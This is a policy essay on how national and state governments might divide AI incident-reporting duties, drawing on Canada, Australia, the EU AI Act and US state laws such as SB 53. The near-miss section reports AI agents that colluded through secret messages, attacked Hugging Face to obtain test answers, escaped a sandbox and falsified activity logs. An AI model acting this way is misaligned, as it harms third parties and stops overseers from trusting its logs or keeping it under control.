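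The arrangement also makes states depend on the national system. If a future Australian government ended the program, as the EPA has proposed to do with the American equivalent, a state that had stopped collecting data would have to start again.

Australia has not yet had to decide whether to apply this model to AI. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws and did not propose a general AI act.

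### Two kinds of European rule

EU law can set either a floor or something close to a ceiling, depending largely on the treaty article a measure is based on. Article 193 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes environmental measures a floor. A member state may keep or introduce stricter protection if it complies with the rest of EU law and notifies the European Commission, the EU's executive. In 2005, for example, the EU's highest court let Germany set stricter limits on landfill waste than an EU directive required and apply them sooner.

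The AI Act of 2024 rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonize national laws so that companies can operate in a single market. According to its first recital, the act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act allows it. Member states may still protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, and may set stricter limits on police use of live facial recognition. They also keep control over national security.

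Suppose France wanted AI developers to report near misses within 24 hours. Under the AI Act, a developer could argue that France was adding rules on a subject the EU had already harmonized, and would probably win. If the act were an environmental measure, France could probably pass the law and notify the Commission.

France could ask for an exception under Article 114, much as California asks for a waiver to set its own car standards. The Commission normally has six months to decide, and the request is approved if it misses that deadline. But a new national rule must concern the environment or the workplace, and it must use new scientific evidence to address a problem specific to that country. A catastrophic AI risk would rarely qualify, because it threatens every member state.

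### Who supervises AI models in Europe?

The AI Act separates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, from the AI systems that companies build with them. National authorities supervise most systems. Only the Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. Those duties began in August 2025, and the act gave the Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that would also give the AI Office supervision of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

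The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS found that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law. They extend to large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental damage.

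Developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies that sign it two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death. The theft of weights can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, which is not the case under the three American state laws. The act does not require outside evaluation in every case, and its near-ceiling prevents member states from adding some duties that an American state has already adopted, such as the yearly audits Illinois will require.

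The EU has a mild version of a spillover test, called subsidiarity. In areas where it shares authority with its member states, the EU should act only if they cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and it can do better because of the action's scale or effects. This test is much easier to satisfy than Canada's, because a common market can justify EU action without proof that a member state's inaction would cause grave harm elsewhere.

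### Spillovers or a single market?

The table shows how each approach would treat a lower-level government that wanted AI near misses reported within 24 hours. The first two rows assume the country applied its emissions model to AI, and the last column gives the probable result.

| Approach | Main reason for the central rule | What the lower government may do | Fate of the near-miss rule |
|---|---|---|---|
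| Canada's carbon backstop | Grave harm outside the province | Run its own system if it meets the minimum | Survives |
| Australia's emissions report | One national report without duplication | Use the national data and regulate for other purposes | Could be displaced if it asked for the same information |
| EU environmental law, Article 193 | Environmental protection | Go further and notify the Commission | Would survive if the article applied to AI |
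| EU AI Act | A single market and common protection | Add rules only where the act or treaty allows | Probably invalid |

Of the three, only Canada requires large spillovers across provincial borders before the national government can act, and only when Parliament relies on the national concern doctrine. This protects provincial autonomy, but it could prevent the federal government from collecting useful information about local harms. For example, provinces use software to award welfare benefits, and a court might well find that errors in it cause no grave harm across a provincial border. Australia could require the companies that supplied the software to file a national report, and the EU could do the same as part of regulating its market.

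The reason for a central rule also tends to determine what lower governments may add to it. A government that sets a minimum to prevent harm has little reason to object when a province or member state does more to prevent it. If the aim is to give companies one set of rules, every local addition partly defeats that aim, even when the addition makes people safer.

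## Should a national reporting minimum cover only risks with large spillovers?

Congress has a good reason to require reports about dangers that cross state lines, but that does not mean it should require reports only about those dangers. Unlike Canada's Parliament when it relies on the national concern doctrine, Congress does not have to show grave harm outside a state before it acts, so it can choose the scope of a reporting floor on policy grounds. Most participants in the American debate agree that the federal government should deal with catastrophic AI risks, but they disagree about whether states may deal with them too and about who should handle everything else.

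### Four views of the federal role

Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and leave children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. He calls states "laboratories of democracy" that can test different rules and give Congress examples to build on, Keith reports. Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes nearly the same division in *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, with a federal floor for existential safety, national security and cross-border harms. He thinks AI is too big and changes too fast for one legislature to manage, and that independent governments will notice things a single regulator would miss.

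Governors of both parties have taken a similar position. On November 22, the National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) announced principles for the incoming Congress, drawn up by a council led by two Democrats and two Republicans. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the principles would make the federal government responsible for national and international risks and let states govern how people use AI in areas that states already oversee.

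Fiefia and Weinberg would both leave states some role in addressing catastrophic risk. Weinberg would let them exceed the federal floor. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah reporting bill, so he evidently does not think states should wait for Congress.

Other writers would make federal authority over these risks exclusive. Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) argued in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that states lack the staff and the classified intelligence to judge the dangers of AI models. They also thought it unfair for California to decide how much risk the whole country accepts when most Americans cannot vote there. Frazier, in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*, places frontier models "squarely and exclusively in the authority of the national government". Frazier gives the example of biological weapons, arguing that AI has made them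 easier to create, that defenses have not kept up, and that a country can't prepare for an undetected synthetic pathogen state by state.

Both pieces are mainly about laws that would change how companies build models. Ball and Rozenshtein were responding to California's SB 1047, which would have made developers give "reasonable assurance" under oath that their models could not cause mass casualties or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. They wanted Congress to displace state licensing, mandatory technical standards and most liability for what users do with a model, but their list does not include reporting. Frazier would even encourage states to "specify disclosure obligations in specific contexts". The case for exclusive federal control is therefore much weaker for reports than for rules about training.

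The Center for American Progress and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) want federal law to cover much more. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) calls for a "strong federal floor of protections" that states could exceed. That floor would begin by banning the most dangerous uses of AI and would draw on state laws against abusive surveillance, algorithmic discrimination and algorithmic pricing. New Hampshire and Oregon, for example, bar police from using real-time biometric surveillance in public without a warrant. EPIC's Alan Butler wants Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. EPIC called the White House's March framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast.

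The argument for a broad federal floor is that most people are more likely to encounter AI in a job application or on a child's phone than in a catastrophe. But Alvarez's floor consists mainly of prohibitions and privacy rights. Congress could ban a use of AI without requiring reports on it, or require reports on a legal use, so support for a broad floor does not show how broad a reporting duty should be.

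Technology companies and free-market groups tend to favor one national standard. Matt Schruers of CCIA, a trade association, told the December panel that preemption was not a goal for its own sake and that the "real question" was whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". The R Street Institute (2025), a free-market group, complains that states cannot agree on what "high-risk" means or who counts as a "developer". It warns of a "Sacramento effect", in which companies everywhere follow California because it is the strictest large market. It expects small companies to suffer most because they have the fewest people to do the paperwork. States would keep their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and product recalls, and their power over data center permits.

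This worry is reasonable for state AI laws as a group, but it has little to do with frontier reporting. The three state laws on frontier reporting are nearly alike and apply mainly to very large companies, for which Weinberg calls the compliance costs "a rounding error." If Congress extended national reporting to hiring tools or chatbots, however, the small companies R Street has in mind could well have to file.

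### Harm that crosses borders and harm that recurs

Harm can look national because it starts in one state and reaches people in others, or because people in every state use the same product and it harms them separately in each. One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a single state, such as Ohio, could protect its own residents if every other state did nothing.

| Risk | Where the harm falls | Could Ohio protect its residents alone? |
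|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | Potentially everywhere, because infections spread | No |
| Large cyberattack | Wherever the victims and their customers are | Rarely |
| Stolen model weights | Anywhere the thief, or a later buyer, uses the model | No |
| Chatbot harming a minor | On a child and family, in any state where the company offers the chatbot | Largely, by regulating chatbots offered in Ohio |
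| Biased hiring tool | On job applicants, in any state where employers use the tool | Largely, by regulating employers in Ohio |
| Election deepfake | On one state's voters in a state race, and on the whole country in a federal one | Partly |

The number of victims does not determine whether a harm spills across state lines. If a chatbot seriously harmed 20 children in each state, the national total would be 1,000, far above the 50 casualties that define a catastrophe in the frontier laws. But a strict Ohio law could protect Ohio's children whatever Nevada did. A theft of model weights might hurt nobody for a year, yet Ohio could not make a developer in Nevada guard its weights well.

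Hiring tools also fit the economists' case for local choice. Ball and Rozenshtein, who want model safety to be a federal matter, think states could reasonably differ over AI in job searches. An applicant turned down in Columbus is no worse off because Nevada allows the same software. There is some spillover when an Ohioan applies for a remote job at a Nevada company, but it is small compared with that of a pathogen.

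Deepfakes are harder to classify by spillover. Minnesota and Texas ban political deepfakes for a period before an election, and a fake recording of a candidate for governor mostly harms that state's voters. A fake about a Senate candidate can help decide which party controls the Senate, so one state's lax law can harm people in the other 49. The person who made the fake may also be outside the state's jurisdiction. A strict spillover test would treat political deepfakes differently depending on which office the candidate was seeking.

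Any such list will also go out of date. Bullock illustrates this with the history of electricity. Early power plants had to be within a few miles of their customers, and cities did most of the regulating. Alternating current then let companies send power much farther. In 1935, Congress took over interstate transmission and wholesale sales but left retail sales to the states. Nobody could have sensibly drawn that line in the 1880s. Bullock's rule of thumb is that states have the best claim to purely local matters of health and safety, and the federal government to interstate commerce and national security, but he says there is no simple formula for the rest.

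### Reports about local harm can help other states

The toxics inventory showed that national figures can be useful even when the pollution stays near the plant. The case for them may be stronger for AI, because the same model can cause the same harm in many places.

A chatbot might have a flaw that leads to serious self-harm in one of every million young users each year. A state with 500,000 young users would see about one case every two years and would probably treat it as an isolated tragedy. Nationally, 50 million young users would mean about 50 cases a year. Each harm is local by the test in the table, but only someone with the national figures could see the pattern.

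Defenders of a narrow duty can fairly reply that the company already has the national figures, so one large state could demand and publish them, much as California does with safety frameworks. States could also agree on a common form and pool what they receive. Neither approach would need an act of Congress, but they depend on the large state keeping its law and on states choosing to cooperate.

The number of companies that would have to report also matters. A handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, and each could file a yearly count at little expense. But the effect of hiring software depends partly on how each employer sets it up and which applicants it screens. Measuring that effect fully would require reports from thousands of employers, and a hospital in Maine might learn very little from a figure reported by a warehouse in Texas.

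The objection therefore holds for harms caused by a flaw in one widely used model, even if no harm crosses a state line. It is less persuasive for harms that depend mainly on local decisions about how to use AI.

### Small incidents can warn of large ones

A floor limited to catastrophic risk could also fail to serve its purpose if it required reports only after a catastrophe. California encountered this near-miss problem within seven months.

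OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents found a message board where some of them had been leaving secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. Some falsified parts of their activity logs. These details come from the San Francisco news site Mission Local, which drew on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California office that receives incident reports, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had reached the same conclusion in July.

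The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, was less certain. It thought the attack might meet parts of the law's category for models that deceive their developers, but doubted that it met all of them. The institute called the billion-dollar threshold an "exceptionally high bar" for a reporting duty that imposes little burden. Whichever reading is right, an office wanted to know about such events and did not think the law entitled it to a report.

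A rule that requires reports only of disasters can miss many earlier failures of the same kind. Suppose each failure has a 1 in 200 chance of becoming a catastrophe. On average, 199 failures will come before the first catastrophe. After 20 failures, there is still a 90 percent chance that none has become a catastrophe, so a government that hears only about catastrophes will probably know of none of the 20.

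The threshold can also miss repeated harm, because the laws count losses from a single incident. If thieves used a stolen model in ten separate attacks that each caused $200 million in damage and injured nobody, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single attack would reach the $1 billion threshold.

A report that arrives after 50 people have died comes too late to serve its purpose. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed. SB 53 was meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence before anyone wrote stricter rules, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had recommended.

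Many now agree that California's definition is too narrow. In August, OpenAI itself asked the state to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation (Chen, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, thinks Newsom should have signed the earlier and stricter SB 1047 (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Newsom's 85-page plan would extend disclosure to loss-of-control events. He presented it on November 18 as a template for federal law (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*, 2026).

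The usual objection is that "near miss" is vague, so cautious companies would report every odd result and bury the important ones. Singer and colleagues accept that sorting reports will be one of California's harder jobs. But the volume need not be large. Eighty reports, roughly the number of losses of control that California alleges, would cost OpenAI $800,000 at 20 hours a report and $500 an hour, which is very little for a company of its size. A law can also avoid the term by naming specific events, such as a theft of weights or an agent's escape from a test environment. The July version of the FRONTIER Act did this for theft and loss of control.

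Congress could keep the spillover rule, limiting a reporting floor to dangers that cross state lines, and still require reports of events that caused no harm, provided it judged each event by what it could have led to. The mistake is to use the size of the harm both to choose which risks the law covers and to decide when a company must report.

### One state's rule can change a product sold everywhere

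Frazier is more concerned about spillovers from state laws than from AI itself. A farmer can build separate pens for pigs bound for California, but training a second frontier model to suit one state is a "billion dollar undertaking". A developer will therefore build one model that satisfies the strictest large state and offer it to everyone. The R Street Institute quotes President Trump making a similar point, that "the most restrictive state of all will be the one that rules".

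If this is right, sorting risks by where the harm falls is not enough. A state rule against biased hiring tools addresses a local harm, but if a developer could comply only by retraining its model, people in every state would get the retrained model. On this reasoning, Congress should also set the rules for hiring tools and chatbots, because state rules can affect people in other states even when the harm is local.

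The answer depends on what a state requires. Frazier's argument is much weaker against reporting than against rules on training or release, because a developer can send New York a report about the same model it offers in Texas. Many rules about use can also apply in one state without affecting others. For example, an employer in Colorado can switch off a feature that an employer in Utah leaves on.

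Reporting can still affect the product indirectly. A developer that has to tell New York about every escape from a test environment will probably build stronger test environments, and users everywhere will share the benefit or the cost. The toxics inventory seems to have worked this way, and the people who wrote these laws presumably hoped for this effect. It would be a problem only if the state measured the wrong thing, for example if developers avoided a useful safety test because they would have to report a bad result publicly.

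The objection supports limits on what states may require, but it is not a reason for Congress to require more reports. A legislator who fully accepted it could vote for both a narrow national reporting duty and a separate ban on state rules about training.

### The federal government may need the practice

Bullock makes a case for federal reporting that does not depend on spillovers. It runs as follows:

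1. AI could have extremely serious consequences for national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
2. If so, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work, because it has far more money and expertise than any state and is the only government that can realistically run sensitive national security projects.
4. An agency cannot acquire the necessary skill in days or even months.
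5. The federal government should therefore begin now.

Officials who read incident reports every week learn what normal failures look like, which companies explain them well, and whom to call. On this argument, a federal reporting duty would be worth having even if California's law already produced every useful document, because part of its purpose is to train the officials who read the reports.

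Bullock's example of an unprepared government is from June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, the company had to withdraw the model from the public altogether. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified this. He objects that officials seemed to have been caught by surprise and had to improvise, using legal powers not designed for AI and giving the company no due process.

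Bullock (2026) and his co-author Christoph Winter call their general strategy "radical optionality". They argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but acquire the information and staff they would need to regulate well later. They rank reporting duties and whistleblower protections first, because these hinder innovation so little, and money for staff second. Bullock notes that the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The June federal draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the American center.

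The most obvious doubt is whether officials would use the information they received. Bullock acknowledges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signaled skepticism about AI safety, and officials would gain no expertise from filings they did not read. At the December panel, Butler raised the similar question of whether existing agencies have the knowledge and coordination to oversee AI. Bullock answers that the legal structure is still worth putting in place for a later administration. Libertarians have the opposite fear, that the government would overreach. Bullock writes that they may see it being handed a hammer on the promise that it will not start "hallucinating nails", and he admits that he cannot rule this out.

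I find no support in this argument for a broad reporting duty.

Reading reports about hiring software would do little to prepare officials for the theft of a frontier model. Their need for practice is therefore a reason to require reports on the same catastrophic risks that the spillover test covers. Congress can meet that need without displacing state law, because a federal office can learn from its own reports while California collects others.

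### Three ways to write the limit

A company told to report "risks with large spillovers" would not know which events to report, so a statute has to use criteria that are easier to observe. Drafters could list types of risk, set a minimum size of harm, or cover only large developers.

The table applies each method to six hypothetical incidents. The risk list covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, stolen model weights and loss of control. The harm threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The developer threshold is $500 million in yearly revenue.

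| Incident | Large potential spillover? | Listed type of risk | Size of harm | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a large developer's weights, and nobody is hurt | Yes | Reported | Missed | Reported |
| A startup with $100 million in revenue loses control of a frontier model, without harm | Yes | Reported | Missed | Missed |
| A large developer's trading agents cause a $3 billion market crash | Yes | Missed | Reported | Reported |
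| A small company's medical software, sold in one state, injures 60 patients there | No | Not reported | Reported | Not reported |
| A large developer's chatbot harms one teenager | No | Not reported | Not reported | Reported |
| A criminal uses a small company's model to shut down one town's library computers | No | Reported | Not reported | Not reported |

A list of risks gets two of the six cases wrong. It includes the library attack, which is minor and local, and it omits the market crash because nobody thought to list it. The second error is more serious and will become more common as AI changes. Congress could let an agency add to the list, but an agency that disliked the law might never do so.

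The size of the harm is a poor guide to what the minimum should cover. It wrongly includes the 60 patients, whose injuries all happened in one state, and leaves out both near misses. Companies may also be unable to judge it in time. A developer that discovers a theft on Monday cannot know by Thursday whether the thief will eventually do $1 billion of damage.

A limit based on the developer would also wrongly include the teenager's case and leave out the startup. Without further conditions, it would include any trivial fault in a large company's products. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) nevertheless published a case for regulating companies instead of particular models or uses. American law already does this in banking and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. A rule that applies to a company still covers it after its training methods change, while a rule tied to a model's features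 can go out of date and may be hard to update.

However, revenue is a weak measure for a young industry, since a company can raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before it sells much. Adding a computing threshold helps, but it can miss a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. Any limit based on developers also leaves out other companies that might notice trouble first, such as a cloud provider that sees a thief running a stolen model. CSIS notes that SB 1047 would have placed duties on computing providers as well as developers, but SB 53 and New York's law do not.

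These methods work better together if each serves a separate purpose. A law can use computing power and revenue to determine which companies must file, and a list of events to determine what they report, with a general category for anything else that could plausibly lead to a catastrophe. Deadlines can then depend on the size of the harm, with a call required within 24 hours for an incident that threatens lives and a written report within a few days for a harmless escape. The state laws already combine all three limits, but most of their incident categories require harm before a company has to report anything.

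The general category would be the least certain part, and companies would dispute what it covers. But without it, the trading agents would go unreported until Congress amended the list.

### What a narrow duty does to other state laws

Whether a narrow federal duty is safe depends on what happens to state law. Suppose a state has five reporting laws, covering frontier incidents, chatbots that harm minors, bias in hiring tools, election deepfakes and training data. Congress then requires reports only on frontier incidents.

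A floor adds the federal report to all five state laws. With one-to-one preemption, the federal report replaces the state's frontier report and the other four laws remain, so some government still collects information on every subject. If Congress bars all state laws on AI reporting, only the federal frontier report remains. The federal duty is equally narrow in each case, but under broad preemption the public loses four kinds of information that the federal report doesn't replace.

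Congress could also choose something in between. Dean Ball, who wrote the 2024 article with Rozenshtein, later proposed a federal transparency law slightly stronger than the state ones. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from passing certain laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. Bullock praised the proposal for being clear about which laws it would displace, but thought the mental health category was much too broad. He suggested two years instead of three, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years before he wrote. At the December panel, Fiefia also objected to the length of a three-year bar, calling three years "a lifetime in AI."

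Much of the argument over scope is about preemption. If a narrow federal law will override state rules on chatbots and hiring, people who care about those subjects have to demand that Congress cover them too, or oppose the bill. Weinberg points out that the June draft offered only a study of AI's effect on jobs, and infers that Congress would also do too little wherever it stopped states from acting. Bullock thinks it makes no political sense for a bill with no child safety provisions to displace child safety laws, which have powerful supporters. He expects many opponents of the June draft would have supported it or become neutral if it had clearly displaced only the frontier laws.

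Broad preemption also makes mistakes harder to correct. States have passed AI laws much more easily than Congress has, so a modest federal law could stay in place for years while the risks grew. No one on the December panel expected a comprehensive federal law within twelve months.

One-to-one preemption can leave a gap in reporting if it matches federal and state laws by subject rather than by the events they cover. Suppose the federal law requires a report only when an incident kills or injures more than 50 people, and displaces state laws on "incident reporting". States could no longer require reports of near misses, and the federal government would not collect them either. To avoid this, the preemption clause would have to describe the events that companies must report to the federal government, and leave states free to ask about all the others.
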